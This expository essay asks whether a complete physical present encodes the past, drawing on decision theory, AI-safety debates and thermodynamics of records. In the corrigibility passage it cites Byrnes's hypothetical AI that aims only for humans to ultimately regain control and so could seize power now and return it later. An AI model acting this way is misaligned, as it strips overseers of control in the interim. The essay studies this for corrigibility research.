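# Does the complete physical present encode the past? Preferences over states and preferences over histories

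## States, histories and why the difference matters

Theories of rational choice start from an agent that ranks outcomes, and most of them leave open what an outcome is. It may be a state, meaning the condition of the world at one time, or a history (or trajectory), meaning the whole sequence of states up to that time. An agent with a state-based preference ranks outcomes only by the state at some chosen time, while an agent with a history-based preference may rank two outcomes differently because of how they came about. Under some kinds of physical law, a complete description of the present also fixes the past, which complicates a distinction that looks plain in everyday cases.

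Suppose a woman of seventy wants never to have told a lie. This does not sound like a wish about the world's present condition. Two versions of her life could lead to the same evening, with the same house, friends and reputation for honesty. In one of them, she lied to her brother about some money forty years ago. The brother is dead, nobody else knew, and she has forgotten it. Nobody could tell the two evenings apart, yet only the life with the lie fails by her own standard.

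Still, the lie had physical effects. It moved the air in a room and changed something in the brother's brain, and those disturbances spread into the surrounding matter. If the laws of nature never erase such differences, the two evenings differ even now, in the positions and motions of particles that no one will ever measure. So whether her wish concerns the present depends on how finely we describe the present and on whether the laws preserve small differences.

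### Describing the world

A microstate is a complete physical description of a system at one time. In classical physics it specifies the position and momentum of every particle, and in quantum theory it is the full quantum state. Classical physicists picture a microstate as one point in phase space, an abstract space whose coordinates are these positions and momenta. The system's history is then a curve through that space. The forum post *Liouville's Theorem and the Second Law* uses this picture to introduce the mathematics.

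A macrostate is a coarse description, such as a temperature or the text on a page, that a great many microstates share. Physicists use the term coarse-graining for deciding which microstates count as the same for some purpose and grouping them. The woman's two evenings are different microstates, but they fall into the same group for her friends or her biographer.

A record is a present feature of the world that reliably correlates with a past event and that someone can read without knowing the whole microstate. Bank statements and scars are records. In the example, the lie to the brother left traces but no record.

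Researchers who build decision-making systems work with much smaller states. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, an agent sees the full state and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The state is full only for the purposes of the model, so a chess program's state includes where the pieces stand but not what they are made of. It must also include some history. A player may castle only if neither the king nor the rook has moved before, which the board does not show, so the programmer adds a flag to the state to track this. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is the same model for an agent that receives only observations correlated with the state, like a card player who sees only one hand.

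Both models usually place the agent outside the state it acts on. But an embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, so its memory and choices are part of the world's state. If it remembers different pasts in two situations, those situations are different states.

### Rules that keep the past and rules that lose it

Suppose a system has three possible states, A, B and C, and a rule determines its next state every minute. Under a cyclic rule, A goes to B, B to C, and C back to A. Under a merging rule, A and B both go to C, and C stays C.

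| State now | Cyclic rule: next state | Cyclic rule: state before | Merging rule: next state | Merging rule: state before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | C | none |
| B | C | A | C | none |
| C | A | B | C | A, B or C |

Both rules are deterministic, so anyone who knows the current state can work out every later one. Only the cyclic rule also lets them work out the earlier states. If the cyclic system is in C at noon, it was in B at 11:59 and in A at 11:58, and so on back to when it started. Under the merging rule, a system that started in A and a system that started in B are both in C a minute later and stay there, so knowing that a system is in C isn't enough to work out which of the two states it started in. Two different histories that end in the same state, under a given description, are called merging paths.

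Dynamics are reversible if each complete state has exactly one predecessor and exactly one successor. The cycle meets this condition, unlike the merging rule. Reversibility in this sense does not imply that anyone could actually undo a process. The backward rule can also differ from the forward one. In reverse, for example, the cycle goes from A to C to B.

The first lecture of physicist Leonard Susskind's mechanics course, *The Theoretical Minimum* (2007), uses toy systems like these to introduce determinism and reversibility. They have a finite number of states, some of which cycle among themselves. In *Entropy and conservation of information*, Susskind (2013) claims that proper laws of physics in the real world are also reversible, and so preserve the distinctions between states. He treats this conservation of information as more fundamental than energy or temperature.

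If the underlying law is reversible, different pasts lead to different complete physical states, though everyday experience seems to contradict this. A book pushed across a table comes to rest, and it looks the same whether it started fast from the far end or slowly from nearby. The Theoretical Minimum attributes such cases to ignored degrees of freedom. Friction has turned the book's motion into a little extra warmth in the table, and a description that leaves out this warmth shows several paths to the same final state.

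Chemists use "microscopic reversibility" for the narrower principle that every elementary reaction at equilibrium runs, on average, at the same rate as its reverse. The question about preferences requires only that each complete state have a single predecessor.

### The pizza argument and Shah's reply

The dispute over states and histories grew out of coherence arguments about rational agents. These arguments are meant to show that an agent must maximize expected utility or else defeat its own purposes. An agent that maximizes expected utility assigns a number (a utility) to each outcome and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

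In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of a pizza customer who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one penny to have pineapple instead. Before the slice arrives, the customer accepts a free switch from pineapple to onion, then another from onion to mushroom. The customer ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another strategy, keeping the original slice, does strictly better. An agent that avoids such losses must rank the toppings in some consistent order, though the argument doesn't determine which order.

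The customer has lost something only if all that matters is the pizza and money they end up with. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, exposes this assumption by describing a different customer, who has no preference about toppings but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. This customer behaves in the same way, but the behavior isn't self-defeating, because a penny is a fair price for the entertainment.

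Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had put the point in general form in 2018. If utility may depend on whole histories, some utility function makes any behavior whatever optimal. The recipe is short. Take the agent's policy, meaning the rule that gives its action after each possible history. For a history *h* and an action *a*, set

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise,

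and add up the scores over a fixed number of steps. The agent earns 1 at every step, and no other course of action can earn more. The recipe works for a chess champion and equally for a robot that only twitches. Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, a research group, gives the human version in a reply to Shah. A traveler pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home, and an airline that boasted of having drained the traveler's money would have misunderstood what a holiday is.

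Shah's construction is correct, but it predicts nothing, because it fits a utility function to behavior after the fact. It shows that we can't infer what an intelligent agent will do from the premise that it maximizes some utility function unless we also restrict what utility can depend on. Yudkowsky does not really deny this in his text. In an example about trading fruit, he allows that a person may prefer some particular apples to others, and he asks for consistency only after the person has said everything that matters to them.

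There may be good reasons to expect agents that care mainly about results. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that competition may select for agents that are well modeled as maximizing an objective, and that reinforcement learning uses an explicit objective in training. Byrnes also expects powerful AI systems to care about the distant future. But these are claims about how such agents come to exist, and they do not follow from the coherence theorems.

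### One round trip, two verdicts

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares preferences over states with preferences over histories. He describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. The money stands for anything the agent values.

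If the agent's preferences concern states, and the states are just the three cities, then no fixed assignment of values to the cities explains all three payments. The agent paid $150 to return to where it started, when it could have stayed there. If its preferences concern histories instead, the trip shows only that the agent prefers going round in a circle to the alternatives, and an observer has no grounds to criticize it.

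Ngo noticed that even calling the traveler incoherent depends on describing its states coarsely. The traveler who comes back to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the journey. Strictly speaking, it never returned to its first state, so it paid for three steps toward a new one. To say that it went in circles, one must first assume that the sunburn and the memories do not count. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the essay's overall argument.

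The difference also matters for AI systems that let people switch them off or change their goals. Byrnes compares two aims that such a system might have. One is that humans will remain in control, and the other is that humans will ultimately wind up in control. A system with the second aim could take power from people now, hand it back much later, and still achieve its aim completely, because that aim concerns only the final state. Byrnes argues that the first aim cannot be reduced to a ranking of states at some time long after the plan is over.

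Current work uses both kinds of outcome. *Math for AI safety* defines utility on trajectories, while *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines it on final outcomes. Economists and engineers have long known how to turn many preferences over histories into preferences over states by adding information to the states, as the chess programmer does with the castling flag. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how much information they have to add. His decision maker may, for example, weigh risk differently after a run of losses, so the current physical state alone doesn't determine the decision maker's preferences. Haskell groups two histories together only if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they stay equivalent when the same further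 step is added to both. This grouping gives the smallest memory that the preferences require, which can be far smaller than the full history.

### Does the restriction to states restrict anything?

Haskell's model adds the memory to the physical state. A reversible world might not need this addition, because its complete physical state would already differ wherever the past had differed. Ngo raised this possibility in a footnote. His example of a goal that can't be judged from any single state was to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. In any given year, the records of earlier readers may be missing or forged. But he conceded that if the laws of physics are reversible, the present state of the universe contains all the information needed to tell whether the goal was met. He set the objection aside by limiting his claim to macroscopic phenomena.

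He also saw that if the objection held, preferences over states would have all the problems of preferences over histories. One could score each final microstate by the history that led to it, and the twitching robot would then maximize a utility function over states. The pizza argument was supposed to get its force from restricting preferences to states, but if the present fixes the past, that restriction may not rule anything out.

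The comments on Byrnes's essay contain early versions of the three main answers. The first is that under reversible laws a complete microstate encodes its history, so every preference over histories is also a preference over final states. The second is that ordinary records, such as a logbook, preserve enough of the past for a preference about what happened to work as a preference about the present state. The third, which Byrnes holds, is that the distinction survives, and he calls the physical equivalence "kinda an irrelevant technicality".

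## The view that a complete microstate already contains its history

Under reversible laws, anyone who can rank histories can also rank final microstates, by tracing each one back to the history that produced it. The mathematics is sound, but it rests on several assumptions. One of them, that the agent is part of the system, makes it hard to say what it would mean for the agent to choose a final state.

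### From a ranking of histories to a ranking of states

A closed system is one that nothing outside affects. The laws take each of its complete states at time 0 to one state at a later time *T*. Call this map *F*, and suppose it is one-to-one, so that different starting states lead to different final states. The laws also determine every state between 0 and *T*, so each starting state has exactly one lawful history, the sequence of states that follows from it under the laws.

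Now pick any final state *x* that the system can reach. Only one starting state leads to it, and only one lawful history runs from that starting state. Call this history *h*(*x*). Let *U* be any utility function over lawful histories, however odd, and define a utility function over final states by

*u*(*x*) = *U*(*h*(*x*)).

The *U* of a lawful history equals the *u* of its final state, so if one history ends in *x* and another ends in *y*, the first has a higher *U* exactly when *x* has a higher *u*. Likewise, a 30% chance of the first history and a 70% chance of the second amounts to a 30% chance of *x* and a 70% chance of *y*, and the expected utility is the same under either function. An agent that maximizes *U* and an agent that maximizes *u* therefore agree about every gamble over lawful histories.

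Under the previous section's cyclic rule, the possible one-minute histories are A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose an agent wants the system to have stayed out of B for the whole minute. Only the history from C to A qualifies, so the agent can express its wish as a preference for ending in A. Under the merging rule, the histories are A to C, B to C, and C to C, and the agent objects only to the one that starts in B. It can't express this as a preference over final states, because all three histories end in C and a single value for C can't rank two of them above the third.

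In the comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes writes that because the laws of physics are reversible, ranking the possible states of the world at midnight on January 1, 2050 is the same as ranking the possible histories of the universe up to that midnight. In his example, an agent's preference to tell the truth right now, translated into a preference about 2050, becomes "some unfathomably complicated preference" about the positions of atoms.

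Another commenter in the same discussion builds the state-based preference from a ranking of histories, giving a state a score of 0 if it appears in a highly ranked history and −1 if it doesn't. The commenter argues that, because physics is reversible, an AI that optimized this score would act like one that optimized for the histories themselves. The score is cruder than *u* because it sorts states into two classes and loses finer differences between histories. It is also useful only if it depends on which state the system is in at a particular time. Without that, all three states in the three-state cycle would score 0 if even one history ranked highly, because every two-minute history passes through A, B and C.

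### What the translation takes for granted

The function *u* is therefore specific to the chosen time *T*. Suppose an agent in the cyclic world wants the system to have been in A at noon. At 12:01 this is a preference for B, at 12:02 a preference for C, and at 12:03 a preference for A. The matching preference over states changes each minute, even though the agent's wish about noon does not. An ordinary state-based preference, such as wanting there to be many paperclips, can rank states the same way at every time.

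The states must also be specified exactly. Suppose an observer of the cyclic system can't tell A from B and calls both of them "low". If the system is low at 12:01, it may have been in A a minute earlier and moved to B, or it may have been in C and moved to A. The law is still reversible, but in the observer's description different pasts lead to the same present state. A preference that depends on the difference between those two histories can't be expressed as a preference over the present states the observer can distinguish.

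The argument also covers only lawful histories. With three states and three successive minutes, there are 27 sequences, but only three obey the cyclic rule. The lawful sequence A, B, C and the unlawful sequence A, A, C both end in C, so a preference between them can't be expressed as a preference about final states. Impossible histories matter because some theories of choice require agents to consider them, as the end of this section explains.

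Even if the actual laws of physics meet these conditions, the equivalence gives the final state no privileged position. A deterministic law fixes the future as well as the past, so we could also define a utility function on the starting state or any state in between. By this reasoning, a factory manager who wants more paperclips in 2050 has a preference about the exact state of the world in 10 million BC, but we wouldn't conclude that the manager cares about prehistory. Being able to translate one preference into another doesn't settle which of them describes what someone cares about.

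Under some laws, a complete state determines the past but not the future. Suppose each state has exactly one predecessor but several possible successors, and chance decides among them. Histories then branch but never merge, so a final state still fixes everything that led to it. Translating preferences over histories into preferences over final states therefore doesn't require determinism, only that histories never merge.

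### Why the agent has to be inside the state

Paths can merge even when every action is reversible. Suppose a bit starts at 0, and an agent twice chooses whether to keep it or flip it. Both actions are reversible, since a second flip undoes the first and keeping the bit changes nothing. But there are four possible sequences of actions and only two end states. The bit ends at 0 whether the agent keeps it twice or flips it twice. If the agent wanted the bit never to be 1, only the first of these histories is satisfactory, but the final bit doesn't show which one occurred.

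The bit is not a closed system, so it isn't a counterexample to the equivalence. Each action is one-to-one, so we could recover the previous state if we knew which action the agent took. But the choice of action comes from outside the bit, and the bit's state doesn't record it.

The example now also includes a tape with two blank squares, written as 00. When the agent flips the bit, it also flips the next square of the tape, and when it keeps the bit, it leaves that square alone.

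| Actions | Final bit | Final tape |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep | 0 | 00 |
| Keep, flip | 1 | 01 |
| Flip, keep | 1 | 10 |
| Flip, flip | 0 | 11 |

All four end states now differ, so any preference about what the agent did is also a preference about the final bit and tape. The tape alone is enough, because it records both actions and the bit follows from them.

The same counting applies to longer sequences. An agent that makes *n* choices, each among *k* actions, has *k*ⁿ possible sequences of actions. For the end state to show which sequence occurred, there must be at least *k*ⁿ distinguishable end states, because otherwise two sequences would share one. The number of sequences grows exponentially with *n*, but the memory needed to record one grows only linearly, because each extra bit doubles the number of available states. An agent that chose between two actions every second for a year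 would make about 31.5 million choices, and a record of them would fit in roughly four megabytes.

Many preferences need less than this. A single flag, like the chess programmer's castling flag, would be enough to tell whether the bit was ever 1. But a flag that goes up at the first flip and stays up ends up the same after "keep, flip" as after "flip, keep", and so does the bit. If the world as a whole is reversible, the difference between those histories must survive somewhere else, as the book's motion survives in the warmth of the table.

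### A log that only some people can read

The tape works as a record because it starts blank. Suppose nobody knows what was on it at the start, and at the end the bit is 0 and the tape reads 11. The agent may have flipped the bit twice with a tape that started blank, or kept the bit twice with a tape that already read 11. Someone who sees only the final bit and tape can't tell which happened.

Even if we know that the bit started at 0, there are sixteen possible pasts, because each of the four possible starting tapes can be paired with any of four sequences of actions. The bit and tape together have only eight possible states, so each end state has two possible pasts. If every starting tape was equally likely, every final tape is equally likely whatever the agent did, so the tape by itself carries no information about the actions. Cryptographers hide messages in the same way, by combining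 the message with a random string so that only a reader who has the string can recover it.

The agent could more simply overwrite each square with a 0 or a 1, regardless of what was there. The log would then be readable whatever the starting tape. But overwriting is a merging rule, because it erases the tape's earlier contents. A reversible world can imitate it only by moving those contents somewhere else.

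For the system to be closed, its state must include the source of the agent's choices. Suppose the agent carries a two-bit program (0 for keep, 1 for flip) and follows it without changing it. The system now has five bits (the bit, the two squares and the program), so it has 32 possible states, each of which leads to a different final state. Given the final state, we can read the program, undo the actions it specifies, and recover the starting bit and the starting tape. This works whether or not the tape started blank. The tape isn't even necessary, since the program the agent still carries records its actions.

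The five-bit system shows what "the agent included" means in the formal argument and how much the argument requires. Someone can identify the past from a complete state only if they know the whole state, including whatever in the agent led to its actions. Without the program, the exact state of everything else may be compatible with more than one history.

The commenter who proposed scoring final states also pointed out a difficulty with including the agent. Suppose the best histories are those in which an AI just plays tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. An AI that searches through many strategies and settles on tit-for-tat would make the same moves, but the search is part of its history, so both the history and the final state are different. The top-ranked complete states can therefore include some that an optimizing agent can't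 reach by optimizing. The commenter suggested using histories as the AI sees them, with its own workings left out. This might lose little in realistic cases, since we rarely care which exact algorithm an AI runs, but it gives up the completeness on which the formal equivalence depends.

### Different choices need different pasts

Once the agent is part of the state, its options are less clear. In the five-bit system, an agent with the program 01 keeps the bit and then flips it. Under the same laws, it would have flipped the bit twice only if its program had been 11 from the start. In any closed deterministic world, if two options differ now, the states that led to them also differ at every earlier time, unless something breaks a law of nature along the way.

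The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the resulting problem in *Decision-making under determinism*. When we compare our options, it seems right to hold fixed whatever we can't control, including the distant past and the laws of nature. But in a deterministic world, the past and the laws together entail what we will do, so to consider any other option we have to let one of them vary.

The philosopher David Lewis chose to vary the laws slightly. Suppose that Nixon did not press a certain button. To work out what would have happened if he had, Lewis imagines a world that matches ours exactly until shortly before the press. Then a small miracle occurs, meaning a violation of our laws. Perhaps a neuron fires in Nixon's brain that didn't fire in the actual world. Nixon presses the button, and from then on everything follows our laws again. Lewis did not think this gives anyone the power to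 break laws, because the miracle comes before the act, and the act doesn't cause it.

The formal equivalence covers only lawful histories, so the two utility functions can disagree about counterfactuals that involve a miracle of this kind. Suppose the cyclic system goes from A to B to C, and we ask what would have happened if it had ended in A instead. Lewis's method gives the history A, B, A, with a miracle at the last step. The only lawful history of that length that ends in A is B, C, A. If an agent wants the system to have started in A, the miraculous history fully satisfies that preference. But *u* gives the final state A the lowest score, because the score depends on the lawful history leading to that state, which starts in B.

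### Ahmed's bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed invents a case in which this disagreement leads to different decisions. Causal decision theory is the view that we should judge an act by what it would bring about, and its defenders usually understand "would" in something like Lewis's sense.

Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on *P*, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, was such that, given the actual laws, Suzie now lowers her hand. If she raises her hand, she bets one dollar on *P* at ten to one. If she lowers it, she bets ten dollars on *P* at one to ten. Suzie believes that the world is deterministic, and she can move her hand as she likes, in whatever sense makes the choice worth deliberating about.

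| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

On Lewis's account, the world would have been the same in 10 million BC whatever Suzie did now. So *P* must have the same probability, *p*, for both options. Raising her hand has an expected value of 11*p* − 1 dollars, and lowering it 11*p* − 10. Raising it is nine dollars better for any value of *p*, so a causal decision theorist should recommend it.

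But Suzie can also work out that if she raises her hand, *P* is false and she loses a dollar, while if she lowers it, *P* is true and she wins a dollar. Anyone who raises a hand is certain to lose, and a bookmaker could collect a dollar from them each time they played. Ahmed reports that everybody he tried the example on, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred lowering the hand. The causal decision theorists among them agreed, but denied that their theory recommends raising it.

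Ahmed then describes the same choice as a bet. Suzie can win ten dollars only if she raises her hand when the past and the laws determined that she would lower it, which would violate the laws. Raising her hand therefore amounts to a ten-to-one bet that the laws of nature will fail within the next few minutes, and she is certain that they won't.

The bet shows that *U* and *u* can differ. Let *U* score a history by the amount that Suzie is owed under the bet, and take the state just after she moves her hand, before anyone has paid. Suppose that *P* is true, so she lowers her hand. In the miraculous world where she raises it instead, *U* is 10, because *P* is still true. But *u* is −1, because the state with the raised hand traces back to a past in which *P* is false. Suzie should raise her hand if she applies Lewis's method to her preference over histories, but lower it if she goes by the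 translated preference over final states. So whether the two preferences are equivalent depends on whether the worlds being compared are all lawful or include miracles.

One might object that some cells in Billy's table can't occur. If we delete them, Suzie is choosing between losing a dollar and winning one. Ahmed agrees that she should see the choice this way, but argues that a causal decision theorist can't. Such a theorist weights each cell by what would be true if Suzie acted, and on Lewis's account all four cells get some weight.

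Giving up determinism doesn't help either, because the example needs only a correlation between the past and the act. Suppose the laws are chancy and, by Suzie's credences, raising her hand is a one-dollar bet at three-to-one odds with a 20% chance of winning. Lowering it is a three-dollar bet at one-to-three odds with an 80% chance of winning. Raising her hand then loses her 20 cents on average, and lowering it gains her 20 cents. But if the payoffs still depend on a fixed fact about the distant past, she does two dollars better by raising her hand whichever way that fact turns out, so causal decision theorists must still recommend raising it.

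### What it would mean to choose a final state

Ahmed himself concludes that we should give up causal decision theory. He favors evidential decision theory, in which an agent prefers the act that would be the best news. Lowering her hand would be good news for Suzie, since it would show that *P* was true all along. In a later book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed draws out what this implies about choice in general. He thinks we should picture a decision as a choice about which of several roads "that were separate all along" is actual, instead of the fork in a road we tend to picture, with one past behind us and several futures ahead. The roads usually differ in their pasts only in microscopic ways that nobody cares about, but Suzie has money at stake on those differences.

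On this picture, choosing a final state means choosing an entire lawful history, including its remote past, and the formal equivalence holds without exception. But "choose" has lost some of its ordinary meaning, because Suzie doesn't cause anything to happen in 10 million BC. Some philosophers define a cause as something an agent could in principle use to control something else, and on their view her act may count as a cause of the ancient state. Ahmed discusses this way of saving causal decision theory and finds it hard to accept, since everything we do would then influence the distant past.

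One can also keep the laws intact and say how the past would have differed, without claiming that our acts cause it. Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that in a deterministic world, if we had acted differently, the past would have been different too. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, thinks Dorr makes a strong case and notes that a decision theory built on such statements would agree with Ahmed about the bets. It is doubtful that this theory would still deserve the name "causal", since it would let us favor acts for the sake of past events they don't cause.

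Other philosophers have tried to keep both the past and the laws. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that two claims seem true when we hold fixed whatever our choice doesn't affect: if we had chosen differently, no law would have failed, and the universe would not have begun differently. Standard theories have to reject one of these claims, and he proposes an account that allows both. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* likewise attributes the problem to the standard account of "what if" statements, under which a deterministic law would be false if anyone did otherwise. One of its two remedies is to admit impossible worlds, where the past and the laws are as they actually are but the agent does something else. If such worlds count, the final state can't fix the history by itself, because the laws no longer connect the two in every world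 being compared.

Boris Kment proposes a different approach in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*. He evaluates an option at possible worlds that match the actual world in every fact the decision doesn't affect, but tells the agent to assume that the option is compatible with those facts. When Suzie considers raising her hand, she would then assume a past that allows her to raise it, and this assumption rules out the ten-dollar prize.

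Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* suggests that a complete repair will be difficult. In its example, an agent must either endorse or deny a set of deterministic laws that her evidence favors. She wants only to give the right answer, and she compares her options using Lewis's miracles. If the laws are true, they allow only one of her two answers, and giving the other would take a miracle that makes them false. If they allow her to endorse them, endorsing is correct, and denying would have been correct too. If they allow her only to deny them, both answers come out wrong. Her two options are therefore equally good if the laws are true, and denying is better if they are false, so she does best to deny a theory that she thinks is probably true.

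Causal decision theorists want to avoid this and still take the option that causes the better result in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice. Elga proves that no theory can do both if it judges each option by supposing that the agent takes it and averaging over the results. Melissa Fusco replies by treating laws of nature as a kind of predictor. She argues that an agent's probabilities may shift as the agent leans toward one option, which lets a causal decision theorist avoid a key assumption of Elga's proof.

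Much of the equivalence holds whichever side of this dispute is right. In one of Lewis's worlds, the laws hold without exception after the miracle, so tracing the final state back recovers the true history as far as the miracle and goes wrong only before it. So when an agent cares only about what happens from its choice onward, *u* and *U* rank its options the same way, whether or not we allow miracles. Byrnes's case of an AI that should keep humans in control between now and 2050 is an example. The woman of seventy is different, because her wish concerns a lie forty years ago. On Lewis's account, that lie is in the past of either all her present options or none of them, so her wish gives her no reason to prefer one option to another. Ahmed would usually reach the same result, since the pasts behind her options will normally differ only in microscopic detail. He and Lewis would advise her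 differently only if what she cared about in the past were correlated with her present choice.

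## The view that ordinary records carry the past into the present

People who care about the past learn about it from records rather than by calculating it from the positions of atoms. These records may be enough to turn a preference about what happened into a preference about the present.

A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argues that "states contain records", so the state of the world long after an agent has finished acting may depend on what happened while it was acting. As an extreme example, the commenter imagines a world with an "author's logbook" that records every event as it happens. An agent there that cares about history could aim for a logbook with the right entries. Our world has no such book, but the commenter thinks it contains so many records that "manipulating all of them consistently and surreptitiously is impossible".

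Another participant in the discussion asked how much a preference over histories differs from a preference over future states that include a memory of the history. Byrnes answered that if the memory is perfect and nobody can hack it, giving an AI a preference about the memory is one way to make it care about history, though probably a poor way in practice.

### When a record can stand in for a history

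Suppose an agent cares only about whether a dam held all winter. Let *g*(*h*) be "held" or "failed", depending on the history *h*, and let *r*(*x*) be what someone would conclude from the engineers' log and other records in the final state *x* of that history. If *r*(*x*) matches *g*(*h*) for every history the agent might bring about, then scoring final states by their records ranks the agent's options the same way as scoring histories.

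Real records are sometimes wrong. Suppose they are wrong with probability at most ε, whichever option the agent takes, and let *D* be the difference in utility between the dam holding and the dam failing. The expected utility calculated from the records then differs from the expected utility of the history by at most ε*D* for each option. The two rankings can disagree only about options whose expected utilities lie within 2ε*D* of each other. If the records are wrong one time in a million, the errors will rarely affect a decision. But this assumes that ε is small for every option, which is false if one option is to forge the log.

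This translation requires much less than the one based on complete microstates. A person could check the score, since it depends only on the macrostate. Any two microstates with the same words in the log get the same score. The translation also doesn't need reversible laws. If two different pushes would leave a book at the same spot on a table, a film of the push can show which one happened, whether or not the warmth in the table preserves the difference.

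But the translation covers only the parts of the past that left records. Both versions of the seventy-year-old woman's life would get the same score, because her lie left no record.

### A ready state, an interaction and a lasting change

Any record depends on a ready state, an interaction and a change that lasts. When a man walks across a beach that the tide has left smooth, the smooth sand is the ready state, his footsteps are the interaction, and the prints they leave in the wet sand last until the tide returns. His prints would show very little on a beach that thousands of people had already crossed, and they would soon collapse in dry sand.

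When we infer from footprints that someone walked across the sand, we rely on the fact that the sand has prints in it now and the fact that it was smooth before. The philosopher David Albert illustrates this in *Time and Chance* (2000) with billiard balls on a frictionless table. If a ball is at rest now and was moving ten seconds ago, it must have hit something in between. We can conclude this without knowing anything about the other balls. To work out the same collision from the present alone, we would need the current positions and velocities of all the balls.

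We also need a reason to believe that the beach was in its ready state. We may remember seeing it smooth, but that memory is also a record, and it depends on an earlier state of the brain. Every answer of this kind relies on something earlier still. Albert argues that the chain has to end in the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy.

Entropy measures how many microstates share a macrostate. A gas that fills a box has higher entropy than the same gas squeezed into one corner, because its particles have far more possible arrangements. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls.

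Without the past hypothesis, statistical reasoning leads to badly wrong conclusions about the past. Suppose a glass of water contains a half-melted ice cube. Nearly all the microstates that fit this description lead to a more melted cube a few minutes later. But the underlying laws work equally well in reverse, so nearly all of them also trace back to a more melted cube a few minutes earlier. From the statistics alone, we would have to conclude that the ice had formed by chance from lukewarm water. By the same reasoning, the footprints and every history book probably formed by chance too. The past hypothesis rules this out. We have no comparable assumption about the far future, so we can't reason back from a known later state to events that haven't happened yet.

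In similar terms, the physicist David Wolpert writes in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* that to remember an event is to "predict" it backward using only information from the present, which he thinks relies crucially on the second law. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) summarizes his earlier distinction between two types of memory. A photograph-type memory has to start in a prepared state, like the film in a camera. Wolpert argued that preparing a real memory of this type raises entropy overall, so the memory must align with the second law. A computer-type memory needs more precision and computation. The complete microstate is more like the computer type, since someone who knew it would still have to calculate the past from exact data.

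*Information dynamics and the arrow of time* casts doubt on whether arguments of this kind can succeed from a definition of memory and the second law alone. Albert's argument also assumes a particular kind of beginning.

### The chamber and the rotor

Another common explanation relies on erasure. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that resetting a memory raises the total entropy. A resettable memory is therefore irreversible, and it would be as strange for it to record the future as for a smashed egg to reassemble. But this doesn't settle whether a fully reversible memory could record the future. Mlodinow and Brun argue in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (2013) that it couldn't.

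One thought experiment uses a sealed vessel with two chambers and a narrow gap between them. Particles bounce around without friction, and a rotor in the gap works like a turnstile, turning one position forward when a particle crosses to the right and one position back when a particle crosses to the left. Everything in the vessel is reversible, including the rotor. But if most of the particles start on the left, they will almost certainly spread out until the chambers are about equally full, so the system has a clear direction in time.

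Suppose 2,000 particles start on the left with the rotor at position 0. The rotor now stands at 700, and it will stand at 1,000 when the chambers have evened out. Subtracting the starting position from the current one shows that a net 700 particles have crossed so far. Subtracting the current position from the final one shows that 300 more will cross, so the rotor seems to be a memory of the future as well as the past.

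Mlodinow and Brun reject the reply that nobody knows the final position yet, because it assumes that time flows from past to future, which is part of what they want to explain. They accept that the complete state of any system with reversible laws encodes both its past and its future. Their argument depends on the requirement that a memory be able to record more than one thing, which they call generality. A camera chip that could record only one exact scene, and that someone had to replace if even a leaf in the scene moved, would hardly count as a memory.

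They apply the requirement by making small changes to the particles. If we shift the particles slightly at the start, without moving any to the other chamber, they take different paths, but the rotor still counts the crossings correctly. It therefore works as a memory of the past for a large family of starting states. If we instead shift the particles slightly at the end and calculate backward, the result is different. The actual final state is very special because running it backward gathers the particles on the left. Almost any change, however small, spoils this, and the calculation then gives more evenly filled chambers at earlier times as well, so the altered states don't belong to a world where the particles started on the left and spread out. As a memory of the future, the rotor works for only one final state, and its reading can't vary with what happens.

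Generality also rules out correlations that involve no recording. Someone who had calculated all the crossings in advance could build a separate meter that showed the right number at every moment without interacting with the particles. Its readings would match the rotor's, but they would have been wrong if the particles had started slightly differently.

In their full definition of a memory, Mlodinow and Brun also require that small microscopic disturbances don't spoil the match between the record and what it records. The function that reads out a record usually involves much coarse-graining, so a record is normally a feature of the macrostate.

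An agent that wants to use records in place of histories also needs generality. When it compares two options, it needs records that would differ depending on which one it chose. The prebuilt meter doesn't provide such records, so a preference about the meter's reading would give the agent no reason to choose one option over the other.

Records also have a direction in time that complete microstates lack. Under deterministic reversible laws, we can translate a preference about 2030 into a preference about the exact state of the world in either 2020 or 2050. With records, we can translate it only into a preference about the archives of 2050, because the archives of 2020 contain no records of 2030. Mlodinow and Brun think the direction of memory would reverse if entropy began to decrease. In their view, people living then would remember what we call their future, and entropy would still seem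 to them to be rising.

### Traces that nobody planted

People build devices such as rotors and logbooks to keep records, but natural features such as craters on the moon are records too. In *Memory and entropy* (2020), the physicist Carlo Rovelli asks why the world contains so many of these natural traces.

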